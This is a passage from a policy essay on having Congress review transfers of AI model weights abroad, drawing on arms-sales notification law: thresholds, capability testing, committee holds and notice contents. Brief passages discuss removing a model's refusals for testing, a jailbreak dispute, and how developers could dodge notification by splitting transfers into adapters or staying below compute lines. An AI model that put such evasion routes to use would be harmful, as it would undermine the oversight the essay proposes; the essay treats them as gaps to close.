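The Diffusion Rule did not cover publication, the largest kind of transfer, which makes a model's weights available in every country at once, including those where BIS would have presumed denial. BIS described this as consistent with its general practice, and an essay in Just Security points to the intense backlash against Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 California proposal to regulate large models. BIS would have presumed against letting a company send one copy to a laboratory in Warsaw, but the same company could have published the model for everyone, including the Chinese army, without asking. The loophole may be small in practice, because few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid an application.

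Any review of publishing model weights has to happen before their release. The reporter Tony Peng, quoted by Tech Policy Press, observes that published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so a later American ban would mostly restrain law-abiding American companies and researchers. Khawam thinks export controls can still work if they are applied at the right chokepoints. One plausible chokepoint is the period when only the developer has the weights. Another is hardware, since anyone who downloads a very large model still needs many chips to serve many users, and customs officers can stop chip shipments.

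Tech Policy Press argues that the government should review open-weight models before release and ban those that fail. The administration's framework for reviewing frontier models excludes open-weight models, according to the trade publication Forkast, although officials have signalled that this could change as the technology advances.

A law requiring approval before model weights are published would face a constitutional objection that hardly arises for fighter jet sales. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, meaning government orders that stop speech before it happens. If publishing weights is speech, requiring a licence to publish them is probably a prior restraint.

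Scholars disagree about whether distributing model weights is speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech". The government could then restrict them only if it met the courts' most demanding test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's outputs are not well understood as one human communicating with another, but that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its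 weights. It still treats restrictions on releasing open models as a prior restraint, perhaps because a release usually includes code.

Rozenshtein seems to have the better argument about the weights themselves, since nobody can read a trillion numbers and learn what their author thinks. But the courts have not settled the matter, and the nearest precedent is inconclusive. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to post encryption source code online. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide.

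Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor must decide quickly, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the government must bear the burden of proving that it may suppress the film.

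Congressional review modeled on arms sales would do badly by these standards. Legislators can object to a sale for any reason or none, and no court reviews their reasons. Informal review would do even worse, because one committee leader could privately delay a release indefinitely. A judge who was unsure whether weights were speech might find informal review fairly easy to strike down.

A private transfer to one foreign buyer carries less of this risk, because the developer is delivering a product under contract, not addressing the public. It is therefore safer to exclude publication from the approval process explicitly in the statute, so that a successful challenge by an open-weight developer does not invalidate the rest of the law. Congress could still ask developers to report test results when they publish very capable models. Reporting would not stop a dangerous release. To stop one,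 Congress would need a separate law with clear criteria and quick access to the courts.

### What review is worth when rival models are free

On 27 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Sharma reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that the model was within one generation of the American frontier by independent measures. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, reports that even sceptics considered it about as good as the best public models from early in the year.

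By that estimate, Kimi K3 was about half a year behind the best public models when it was released. An American rule against publishing model weights would not have kept foreigners from getting a model that capable, because they could download Moonshot's Kimi K3.

If a foreign buyer can get a similar model for free in six months, refusing to send it an American one delays it by about six months. Informal and formal review of an arms sale together take 50 to 70 days for most countries, so a review of the same length would use up roughly a third of that six-month lead. A buyer who has waited that long may decide that the free Chinese model is good enough.

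Many customers already use Chinese open-weight models, which accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model of their choice, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). That figure probably overstates their share of the whole market, since large companies often buy directly from American laboratories. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the June order further helped Chinese developers by making American models look unreliable. This is plausible, although 18 days is little time to change suppliers. According to another Just Security essay, export controls may buy time but probably cannot determine who leads in AI.

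These are good arguments against reviewing transfers of ordinary models, but weaker ones against reviewing transfers of the most capable ones. The sceptics compared Kimi K3 with public models, but a developer might give an ally a model it has not released. Two models that seem about equal overall can also differ widely in the ability that worries legislators most. In cybersecurity, even a six-month lead could give an attacker time to find many flaws. Congress kept its right to be notified of arms sales even though exporters have long said that if America does not sell a weapon, France or Russia will. It did so partly because it wanted to know whom the United States was arming.

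The supply of substitutes could also shrink. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. A law that exempted most American models on the assumption that Chinese ones would always be available might soon be out of date. The Diffusion Rule's exclusion for closed models that were no better than the best published one handles this fairly well. Congress would not have to review a transfer if the buyer could download an equally good model instead. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, new American models would come back under review once they surpassed the best published model.

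## Setting the threshold for notification

Developers may send a great many models abroad, most of them harmless, so a weights law needs some way to pick out the transfers that Congress should hear about. For arms sales the AECA mostly uses price. The executive must notify Congress of any sale that reaches these values, according to the Congressional Research Service:

| What is sold | NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand | All other countries |
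|---|---|---|
| Major defence equipment | $25 million | $14 million |
| Other defence articles and services | $100 million | $50 million |
| Design and construction services (government-to-government sales) | $300 million | $200 million |
| Firearms (commercial sales) | $1 million | $1 million |

The AECA defines "major defence equipment" as significant military items that cost more than $50 million to develop or more than $200 million to produce. The higher thresholds for allies apply only if every country involved in a sale is on the list. In August 2025, for example, the State Department notified Congress of a deal to support surface-to-air missile systems in Finland, Norway, Poland and Ukraine. Its letter, published in the Federal Register, used the $50 million threshold, presumably because Ukraine is not a NATO member.

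Price is a convenient test because it appears in the contract, and nobody has to judge how dangerous the weapon is. But the much lower threshold for firearms suggests Congress knows that price can be a poor measure of danger, since a million dollars would buy several hundred rifles but not an engine for a fighter jet.

### Dollar thresholds and inflation

The Nelson-Bingham amendment of 1974 set a single threshold of $25 million. Congress added a lower threshold of $7 million for major defence equipment in 1976, and one of $200 million for design and construction in 1980. In 1981 it doubled the first two, to $50 million and $14 million. Congress set the higher thresholds for allies in the Foreign Relations Authorization Act for fiscal year 2003.

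The 1981 thresholds have never changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index averaged 90.9 in 1981 and 313.7 in 2024, so prices were about 3.45 times as high in 2024. In 2024 dollars, the $14 million threshold would be about $48 million and the $50 million threshold about $173 million, and both would be somewhat higher today. Congress is therefore notified of sales that it would have considered too small in 1981, although it never voted for that change.

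Several members have tried to raise the thresholds. In February 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved increases of about two-thirds, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Approves Threshold Increases for Arms Sales Notifications* (2024). The threshold for major defence equipment would have risen from $14 million to $23 million for most countries and from $25 million to $42 million for allies. These increases roughly match inflation since 2003, which makes them a fair adjustment to the allied threshold but a modest one to the $14 million threshold, which was set in 1981.

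In May 2025, Representatives Ryan Zinke and Jimmy Panetta introduced a more ambitious bill, the *Streamlining Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025*, which would roughly double every threshold in the table except the one for firearms. It would raise the threshold for major defence equipment to $30 million for most countries and $55 million for allies. The committee approved the bill 27 to 23 along party lines on 22 July, as Shetty (2025) reports in *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight*. Members also proposed amendments to that year's defence bill that would have raised nine thresholds and lifted the firearms figure to $5 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Proposed NDAA Amendment Would Scrutinize Dual-Use Exports to China* (2025).

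*New House Bill Would Increase Risks of U.S. Arms Sales* (2025), by the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S., called Zinke's bill "one of the largest rollbacks of congressional oversight" of arms sales in 50 years. It listed past sales that Congress would not have been notified of under the bill, including $21 million of Javelin missiles for Qatar and $24.9 million of Harpoon missiles for Thailand. It also argued that cutting notices would not speed up deliveries much, because the executive branch and manufacturers cause most delays.

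The group and Shetty both say that the bill would raise a threshold for allies to $105 million. In the introduced text, however, that figure applies to the annual sales forecast under section 25 of the AECA, and the notification threshold for allies rises only to $55 million. One of the group's examples, an $84 million sale of bombs to Romania, seems to depend on the higher figure.

The bill would greatly reduce notifications to Congress compared with current practice. Even so, after adjusting for inflation, its $30 million threshold for most countries would be stricter than the one Congress set in 1981. Its thresholds for allies are harder to defend as an adjustment for inflation, which would have raised the 2003 threshold of $25 million to only about $43 million in 2024.

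The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3613, Streamlining Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025* (2025) estimates that requiring fewer notices would reduce the government's administrative costs by less than $500,000 over five years. Preparing notices is evidently cheap, so the main drawbacks of a low threshold are delay and the demands on the committees' time.

None of these efforts had succeeded by mid-2026. In June, Zinke offered the same increases again for the next defence bill, in an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment would strike the figures of $14 million and $50 million, so they were evidently still law. Drafters of a weights law should expect any number they write into the statute to last for decades.

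### Orders that stay below the threshold

Suppose a Gulf state wants to buy $24 million of American missiles. A single order would exceed the $14 million notification threshold, so Congress would get notice and 30 days to object. If the state instead placed two orders of $12 million a few months apart, both would fall below the threshold, and Congress might not hear about the missiles before they arrive.

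Representative Warren Davidson's *Foreign Military Sales Reform Act of 2025* would ban federal employees from deliberately splitting transfers to stay below the notification threshold. State Department employees who did so would face a $100,000 penalty and be barred from government jobs. The bill would also require the department's inspector general to report on the practice. The bill shows that at least one member of Congress worries about splitting, but not how often it happens.

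The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) provides better evidence of what a price threshold misses. It examined sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates after the administration used an emergency waiver in 2019 to push through 22 transfers, mostly to those two countries, worth about $8.1 billion. It also found that the department had regularly approved smaller transfers to both countries without telling Congress. Some included components for precision-guided bombs of a kind that members had put on hold in larger deals. These smaller transfers were lawful because the AECA does not require notice below the thresholds.

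The department blacked out the totals in the public version. CNN (2020) obtained an unredacted copy showing 4,221 such transfers since January 2017, worth an estimated $11.2 billion. According to the Arms Control Association, that period ended in late 2019. In under three years, the department approved small transfers worth more in total than the emergency package that caused a public fight.

The average transfer was worth about $2.7 million, far below the $14 million threshold. Most were therefore probably ordinary small orders rather than large ones split up, and a ban on deliberate splitting would have made little difference. Adding together all of a buyer's orders in a year would catch them, but the committees might then receive more than a thousand notices a year about two countries. A more useful rule would require notice, at any price, of an item that a committee had already put on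 hold for the same buyer. Members had objected to what Saudi Arabia would do with the bombs, which did not depend on the size of each order.

### Notices that do not depend on price

The AECA already requires notice of one kind of transaction regardless of price. Section 36(d) requires notice to Congress before the State Department approves a commercial agreement that would help a foreign company make significant combat equipment abroad, either by licensing a design or by providing technical assistance. Congress can block such an agreement by joint resolution, as it can a sale.

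This makes sense because the fee for a manufacturing licence is a poor measure of what the buyer gets. A country that learns to make missiles can keep making them, unlike one that buys a fixed number. Model weights are more like a manufacturing licence than like missiles, because anyone who holds a copy can make more. Section 36(d) is therefore probably the best precedent in the AECA for a weights law.

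The Commerce Department must also notify Congress of some exports. The government has moved certain military items from the State Department's Munitions List to a part of Commerce's list called the 600 series. Under the AECA, major defence equipment remains subject to notification after such a move, and Commerce has a matching rule at 15 C.F.R. 743.5. Without this provision, the executive could have stopped notifying Congress about a weapon by changing which department licensed it.

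In January 2020, the State and Commerce Departments moved some firearms from the Munitions List to Commerce's control. Under 15 C.F.R. 743.6, Commerce must notify Congress of certain semi-automatic firearm exports only if they are worth $4 million or more. The threshold for firearms still on the Munitions List is $1 million. A $3 million order of semi-automatic rifles that would have required notice in 2019 might therefore not require it now.

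The firearms rule illustrates a problem in choosing who sets the threshold. Congress did not change its own figures for more than 40 years, but an executive department that sets the threshold can loosen it.

### Testing price and computing power on one small model

Possible notification triggers for weights are easiest to compare when applied to the same transfer. Suppose an American developer has a very large model that is good at finding flaws in software. It uses that model's answers to train a much smaller one, a technique called distillation. The small model is cheaper to run and keeps most of the large one's hacking ability. The developer gives a copy, free of charge, to its subsidiary in Abu Dhabi, which runs it in a rented data centre alongside other companies' machines.

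A trigger based on contract value misses this transfer because the price is zero. Requiring the developer to value the copy at what it cost to make would not help much. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six computing operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. If the small model has 30 billion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training took about 1.8 × 10^24 operations. A modern chip that completes 400 trillion useful operations a second would need 1.25 million hours. At $2.50 an hour, the training would cost about $3 million, well under the AECA's $14 million threshold.

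A price threshold would also require notifying Congress of transfers it would gain little from reviewing. For example, a foreign bank might pay $100 million for a customer-service model and years of technical support.

Training compute, the total number of operations used in training, is a better measure. The developer knows the figure, an auditor can check it against records of chip use, and the parties cannot change it by adjusting the contract. A compute threshold also resembles the AECA's definition of major defence equipment, which depends partly on the cost of development. But the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the small model used less than a fiftieth of that. A threshold low enough to cover that model would also cover many models with no dangerous abilities.

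The law could count the large model's training as part of the small model's total. This would catch the copy in Abu Dhabi, but it could also catch harmless models such as spam filters, because developers use large models to help train all sorts of small ones, for instance by labelling their training examples.

A fixed compute threshold would also become less accurate over time. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed it, much as inflation has pushed ordinary arms sales over the 1981 thresholds. Better training methods will also let developers build dangerous models that stay below the compute threshold.

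### Measuring what a model can do

A trigger based on measured capability would catch the small model if somebody tested it properly. It comes closest to what legislators care about, since they would want to know about the hacking ability however the developer produced it. The AECA also has a partial precedent for this. For ten years after notifying Congress of a sale, the executive must report any upgrade to the weapon's technology or capability beyond what the notice described, and must do so at least 45 days before delivery.

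Tests are harder to apply than prices, however. A poor result may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to draw it out. The developer has a commercial reason not to test too thoroughly. Even good testers can disagree about what a result means, as the dispute over Fable 5's jailbreak showed in June 2026.

For a weights transfer, the developer should also fine-tune a copy of the model to remove its refusals and test that copy, since the recipient could do the same fine-tuning. Otherwise a dangerous model could pass only because it refused the test requests.

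Classified tests create another difficulty, because a company cannot comply with a threshold it is not allowed to know. The June executive order's use of them may be sensible, since a published test could show attackers what to look for. But a law that used classified tests would have to let developers submit a model and get a binding answer within a fixed time.

### Destination and the security of the site

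Destination is much easier to establish. The developer knows that its subsidiary is in Abu Dhabi, and the United Arab Emirates is not on the AECA's list of close allies, so a trigger based on destination would cover the transfer. If the subsidiary were in London and the law exempted Britain, Congress would not be notified of a transfer of the same model. A law that used destination alone would also require notice for any model sent to Dubai, even a spam filter.

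For most of its history, the AECA has varied the threshold and the length of review by destination, without exempting allies altogether. But a 2025 law ended the notices for commercial sales and manufacturing agreements that fall under a special exemption for defence trade with Australia and the United Kingdom.

That exemption is a poor precedent for weights. A fighter jet based in Norfolk is hard to move to another country unnoticed, whereas an employee could copy a model's weights from London to elsewhere in an afternoon. The law should therefore also take into account how well the site protects the copy.

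The rented data centre in Abu Dhabi would probably fail a strict security standard, because other companies' staff work in the same building. A trigger based on site security would cover this transfer and give the developer a reason to find a more secure site. It would be a bad sole trigger, though, because the most secure recipients are likely to include foreign militaries and intelligence agencies, which can use their copy to break into other people's computers. Legislators would surely want to know about a transfer to a foreign intelligence agency, even if its site were secure.

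### The combination that fails least

The law should use measured capability to decide whether Congress gets a notice, because the other four triggers can each miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one for reasons unrelated to what it can do. Before sending a model abroad, a developer would have to test it if it was trained with more than a set amount of compute, or if it was distilled or fine-tuned from a model that was. Congress would receive a notice if the test showed a dangerous ability that the best published model lacked. A developer that skipped the test would have to file a notice anyway.

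Destination and site security would affect how closely Congress examined the transfer, but not whether the developer had to give notice. Price would affect neither. A copy for an ally's well-guarded facility might need only a short report, while the copy for Abu Dhabi would get a full review.

Under these rules, the developer would have to test the small model because it descends from a large one. The test would reveal the hacking ability, and the developer would notify Congress. The developer would also have to test the spam filter, which would probably take a few hours, but would not need to file a notice for it.

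Developers could still try to avoid notification by splitting a transfer, much as an arms order can be split. Fine-tuning can produce a small separate file, called an adapter, that changes how a model behaves when the two run together. A company could send a fairly ordinary model in March, then in June send an adapter that makes it much better at hacking. The law should therefore require a test of everything the recipient could assemble by combining the new file with the developer's earlier transfers or with published models.

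A dangerous model trained from scratch below the compute line could still avoid notification, so the law should also require notice whenever a company has good reason to believe that its model has a listed ability. This rule depends on the company's honesty, as does much of the testing. Drafters who do not trust developers to test their own models could require notice of every model above the compute line and everything derived from it. That would be simpler to enforce, and the Congressional Budget Office's estimate suggests that the paperwork would be cheap, but the committees would have to find the few important notices among many trivial ones. Testing by CAISI, the Commerce centre that checked Fable 5's safeguards, seems a better solution, provided it has enough staff to test quickly.

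The compute threshold and the list of dangerous abilities will need frequent changes, so Congress should not fix them in the statute as it did the dollar thresholds for arms sales in 1981. Commerce could update them every year. To stop Commerce from quietly loosening the rules, the law could let it tighten them immediately but require 30 days' notice to Congress before any change that would reduce the number of models covered.

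## When legislators are told, what they are told and how long they have

The drafter of a weights law must decide when legislators learn of a transfer large or dangerous enough to require notice. Legislators hear about arms sales twice, first during informal review and then through the formal notice. They learn of commercial sales even earlier because the State Department forwards companies' licence applications to the committees as soon as they arrive, according to the Congressional Research Service. It does not do this for government-to-government sales. A weights law could copy the commercial practice by sending a developer's filing to the committees on the day Commerce receives it.

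### How a hold works

Ranking members can place holds, just as chairs can. This gives the minority party some influence over every large sale, even though it could not win a vote on its own.

Members often use holds to demand information. Meeks said he would clear one sale to Israel "when I get my questions answered", according to The Hill's *Meeks says he will greenlight arms sale to Israel*. Holds can also be selective. After Saudi air strikes killed civilians in Yemen, members held up bombs for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but let air and missile defence systems through, the State Department Office of Inspector General found.

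Some holds end when the member gets answers or the department changes the sale, but others continue because no rule limits how long they can last. In late March 2019, holds were blocking 16 transfers to the two Gulf states. Of the 22 transfers that the administration pushed through that May, members had held 15, six of them for more than a year.

A hold can also end when the department sends the formal notice anyway. Khawam points out that Congress then has no legal way to enforce the hold and can only try to pass a resolution of disapproval.

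### Holds overridden since February 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration informally told the committees about $8 billion in arms for Israel, according to The Standard's *Trump administration backs big arms sales to Israel defying Congress*. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Trump administration moves to send $8 billion in arms to Israel* (2025) reported that the Trump administration sent the formal notice in early February, while one House committee was still reviewing the sales. Meeks had not cleared them. The package included $6.75 billion of munitions and support, and 3,000 Hellfire missiles worth about $660 million. Straight Arrow News' *Trump announces $7B arms sale, circumventing congressional review* reported that Hellfire deliveries would begin only in 2028. A few more weeks of questions would therefore probably have made little difference to that part of the package.

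The administration could override the hold without an emergency waiver by beginning the 15-day formal review that applies to Israel.

The Trump administration has done much the same several times since. Later in 2025 it sent arms to the United Arab Emirates despite another hold by Meeks, according to the Stimson Center's *Eroding What’s Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight*. On 30 January 2026 it gave Meeks one hour's warning before notifying Congress of more than $6 billion in sales to Israel, according to Jewish Insider's *Meeks says Trump WH sidestepped congressional review on arms sale to Israel* (2026). The News International's *Trump officials bypass Congress to push billions in weapons aid to Israel* (2026) reported that the committees had been reviewing those sales for months.

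In June 2026 the State Department cut short the review of more than $700 million in equipment for Turkey. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on State Department Bypassing Congress on Arms Sale*, Meeks complained that officials had invoked no emergency, given no written reason and refused for months to brief him properly.

The latest dispute is over a $2.8 billion sale to Israel of 40,000 bombs weighing 2,000 pounds each. Meeks announced a hold on 16 September because he had not received enough assurance that Israel would use them lawfully, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Places Hold on Trump Administration’s $2.8 Billion Bomb Sale to Israel* (2026). Lee (2026), in *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs*, reported that the department had informally notified lawmakers only the day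 before. But according to Everett and Mueller (2026), in *Shaheen holds up $2.8B arms sale to Israel*, Jeanne Shaheen, the top Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had been blocking the sale since July, so at least one committee leader seems to have known about it two months earlier. Lee expected the hold to have little effect, but by early December there was no obvious public sign that the department had overridden it.

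Much of this account comes from Meeks, who has an interest in describing his treatment as an outrage. The administration could fairly reply that one member of the minority should not be able to block a sale indefinitely when most of Congress might support it. In every override, the objection came from a Democrat. A Republican chair might still be able to block a sale with a hold, since the administration needs chairs to advance its bills.

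The custom of informal review has recovered from a breach before. After the 2019 dispute, a State Department letter appeared to indicate that the administration would let informal review finish before formally notifying Congress of certain weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The custom could recover again, but a law on weights transfers would start without fifty years of practice behind it. The Senate Banking Committee, which oversees Commerce's export controls, also lacks the Foreign Relations Committee's long experience with arms-sales holds.

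Khawam thinks writing the informal process into law would probably be counterproductive, because the process works by being voluntary and confidential. He adds that giving legal force to a committee's hold could raise constitutional problems. These are good reasons not to make holds binding, but they apply less to early notice. Congress could require Commerce to tell the committees about a proposed transfer at least 20 days before formal notification, and leave holds as a custom. The committees would have time to ask questions, even if an administration ignored their objections.

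As the Turkish case shows, officials can also let months pass without answering. A law could deal with this by starting the formal period only once Commerce had answered one round of written questions. Limiting the committees to one round would stop them from delaying a transfer forever by asking new questions.

### What a formal notification contains

On 16 July 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a sale of small attack drones to Greece. The Congressional Record (2026) printed the full notice six days later. It lists the buyer, the manufacturer, the price ($80.1 million, of which $32.1 million is major defence equipment) and the source of the money. Greece would get 350 Switchblade 300 drones, which circle until the operator picks a target and then fly into it, along with 35 control units and an unspecified number of larger Switchblade 600s. According to the notice, officials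 knew of no sales commissions or offset agreements (side deals in which the seller promises to invest in the buyer's economy).

The policy justification that follows is much less informative. In it, officials assure Congress that the sale will not alter the basic military balance in the region and that Greece will have no difficulty absorbing the equipment. They used nearly the same two sentences in January about the helicopters and vehicles for Israel. A legislator would have to ask why Greece needed these drones or what it would do with them.

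The annex on sensitive technology has more substance. It describes how the drone encrypts its video and commands, and how a code ties each drone to its own controller so nobody else can take it over. It warns that an advanced adversary who learned the details could develop countermeasures. The department then reports its conclusion that Greece can give the technology "substantially the same degree of protection" as the United States.

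Officials must do a lot of work before they can make such statements, but Congress receives their conclusions without most of the reasoning. Under a June 2026 memorandum from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (2026), which manages government-to-government sales, the military services must complete a long list of checks before they submit the notification package. For instance, they must review what classified information the sale would disclose and confirm that any plans to stop a buyer from taking sensitive components apart have been approved.

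The whole Greek annex is public, although the equipment includes components classified as secret. When a cover letter mentions a classified annex, any senator can read that annex in the Foreign Relations Committee's office. The AECA lets the executive classify the price, the quantity and the details of an item if publishing them would clearly harm national security. Classified annexes presumably include performance figures and known weaknesses, though this is hard to confirm from outside.

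The two chambers may also count the days differently. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Senate's review period appears to begin when the notice is printed in the Congressional Record. Greece is a NATO member, so the review period was 15 days, which would have ended on 31 July if counted from delivery of the notice and on 6 August if counted from publication. Neither count stops for a recess, so the review period for a notice sent in late July can end while members are away. The chip bill now before Congress would allow 60 days for review instead of 30 during the summer recess.

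### What legislators would need to know about a model

A weights notice could keep the Greek notice's format, but it would need different contents:

| What legislators would need | Closest item in the Greek notice | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version of the model | Type and number of drones | The developer |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Annex on sensitive technology | CAISI, with the National Security Agency for classified hacking tests |
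| Security of the site | Finding that Greece can protect the technology | An outside assessor and US intelligence agencies |
| Rights to alter, copy or pass on the weights | None | The developer, from the contract |
| Everyone who will use the model | The Greek government | The developer and the State Department |
| Payments and side deals | Commissions and offset agreements | The developer |

The first row needs more than a product name, because a developer can change a model without renaming it. The developer could supply a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector could later use the fingerprint to check that the recipient received the version Congress reviewed.

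Test results would be useful only with an account of how the testers got them. A finding that the model could not break into a bank's network is stronger evidence if experts spent a month trying, after removing its refusals and giving it hacking tools, than if testers spent an afternoon asking it questions. The notice should therefore state who ran the tests, how long they spent and what they changed in the model.

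Rights over the weights may be the most important item missing from the format used for arms sales. Legislators should know how many copies the contract permits and whether the recipient may fine-tune the model or offer it to others. The list of users should separate military and intelligence bodies from civilian ones, since "the government" could mean either the tax office or the security service.

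Side deals deserve attention because a buyer might promise to build data centres or invest in the developer in return for a copy of the model weights. The State Department already asks about commissions and offsets in arms sales, so this would not be a new kind of question.

Commerce would probably have to prepare the notice, and could publish most of it. It could classify the details of the hacking tests and any weaknesses found at the site, and keep the developer's trade secrets confidential. The recipient's identity, the country and the rights granted should usually be public, as the buyer and quantity were in Greece's case.

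Arms sales also offer a good example of how to report updates. In May 2026 the State Department told Congress that Singapore wanted more parts for guided bombs, in a notice printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The notice listed the original sale of February 2023, worth $55 million, and an addition of September 2024, then described the new request, which raised the total to $142 million. Readers could see at once that the sale had grown to more than two and a half times its original value. Notices about updates to AI models could likewise show how far test scores had risen since the first version.

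Probably only a few people on the committees would understand this information at first. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which employed scientists to advise members. The Government Accountability Office has since built up a science and technology team, but the team mostly writes longer studies and is not set up to assess a transfer within a month.

Staff would need only limited technical expertise, because they would not have to test the models themselves. Few of the people who review arms sales could design a missile, but they can still ask useful questions about who will use it. Staff would, however, need to know enough to notice a weak test. CAISI could brief the committees, but it is part of the Commerce Department, whose decision they would be reviewing. A few engineers with security clearances, borrowed from GAO or a national laboratory, would give the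 committees a second opinion. That might be enough, since few transfers should meet the capability threshold.

### How other parliaments hear about arms exports

Sweden's licensing agency, the Inspectorate of Strategic Products, consults the Export Control Council before deciding important cases. The council's members come from the parties in parliament. They discuss the cases in confidence, often before the exporter has a contract, and advise the agency's director-general, who makes the decision.

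According to the Swedish government's annual reports to parliament, the council is meant to build broad agreement between the parties and keep policy consistent. Its discussions are secret, so it is difficult to tell how often its advice has changed a decision. It has not prevented controversial exports, since Sweden sold airborne radar systems to Saudi Arabia while the council existed. Its main effect may be to let companies find out early which sales have little political support.

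Under an arrangement dating from 2012, the Dutch government tells parliament about export licences for complete weapon systems worth more than €2 million to most countries outside the European Union and NATO, generally within two weeks of approving them. Parliament hears about sales of the armed forces' own surplus equipment in advance, and this has affected the outcome at least once. In December 2011 a majority voted against selling surplus Leopard tanks to Indonesia, and the sale collapsed the following year.

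Indonesia then bought more than 100 Leopards from Germany, where a cabinet committee approved arms exports in secret. German members of parliament have fought for information mainly through the courts. In October 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government must tell them, when they ask, whether it has approved a particular export, along with the type and quantity of weapons, the buyer and the total value. The government could keep its reasons and any undecided applications secret. Earlier that year it had begun reporting the committee's final approvals to parliament. This made it easier for members to criticise a sale but gave them no chance to object beforehand.

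British ministers publish licensing figures every quarter and report to Parliament every year. Select committees have examined these reports and for years asked to see sensitive applications in advance, but governments refused. The courts have sometimes had more effect. In 2019, in a case brought by a campaign group, the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had unlawfully failed to assess past Saudi violations of the laws of war in Yemen, and ordered them to reconsider the licences.

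Reports made after a sale can still change policy on future sales, which matters when a buyer orders every year and depends on spare parts. They would matter much less for weights, because the recipient would already have a copy and could keep using it whatever parliament decided. Sweden's advisory council is a better model because it is consulted before a sale, though it has even less power than a congressional hold. Acting early also has limits. The Dutch parliament stopped its own country's sale of tanks to Indonesia, but Indonesia got tanks elsewhere.

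### Review time and the pace of new models

If nobody places a hold, the two stages of American arms-sales review together take this many calendar days:

| | Close allies | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Informal review | 20 to 40 | 20 to 40 |
| Formal review | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 35 to 55 | 50 to 70 |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and versions 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 over the next nine months. The gaps between them were 75, 111 and 73 days, or 86 days on average. If Anthropic had filed on each release day to send that version abroad, a close ally would have waited 41% to 64% of the average gap, and another country 58% to 81%. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 29 days after GPT-5.1 in late 2025, so GPT-5.1 would have had a successor before even the quickest review ended.

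Developers have not slowed down since. Six of the holds in 2019 lasted more than a year. At the 2025 pace, Anthropic would have released about four versions of Claude Opus in that time.

These comparisons make the delay look slightly worse than it would be, because some new versions improve only a little on the last one and a recipient may prefer to keep a model it has already tested. But a ministry that wanted the strongest available model to defend its networks would have good reason to complain.

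### The objection about delay, and approving models as a class

Companies and foreign buyers already complain about delays in arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Military Sales TIGER Task Force* (2024) concluded that allies must choose between waiting for American weapons and buying elsewhere, which weakens US influence. Zinke, who later led a similar task force, told DefenseScoop that drones and autonomous weapons are often obsolete by the time they reach the buyer.

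Defenders of congressional review can reply that 50 days hardly matters if the missiles will take three years to make. That holds for missiles, but a developer could send model weights within hours of approval, so review would account for most of the buyer's wait.

But the same speed makes review more important. Congress often has years to pass a law stopping an arms sale before delivery, whereas the review period may be its only chance to stop a transfer of weights.

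The wait can be shortened without giving up the review. During the review, the buyer could use the model through hosted access, unless it needed to run the model on a classified network or somewhere without a reliable connection. Work on the site could also continue.

The developer could file before releasing the model. If informal review began on the first day of the 30 days of early access that June's executive order allows, a close ally could receive its copy 5 to 25 days after the model's wider release, and another country 20 to 40 days after. The committees would start without the final test results, so the formal period could not begin until those results arrived.

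For a recipient that gets every new version, it is probably best to approve a class of models once. Arms-sales rules already do something similar for military GPS receivers. Under the June memorandum, officials can check whether the buyer is on a list of pre-approved buyers, and they need separate approval for the sale only if it is not. A draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would also set a faster timetable for decisions on commercial arms exports to some countries or end users.

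A class approval for weights might let a named ministry receive any of one developer's models at a named site for a year, as long as each model scored below a stated ceiling on tests for dangerous abilities. The developer would report each version when it sent it. For a close ally receiving four versions in the year, separate reviews would take a total of 140 to 220 days, while a class approval would need only one review of 35 to 55 days.

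However, legislators would be approving models that do not exist yet. The ceiling limits this risk only if the tests measure the right abilities, and a model could be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test. The approval should therefore lapse every year, and Commerce should be able to suspend it immediately for versions the developer has not yet sent. Developers would dislike the uncertainty, but they could still request a separate review for any model that exceeded the ceiling.

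## Stopping a transfer: disapproval votes, vetoes and emergency waivers

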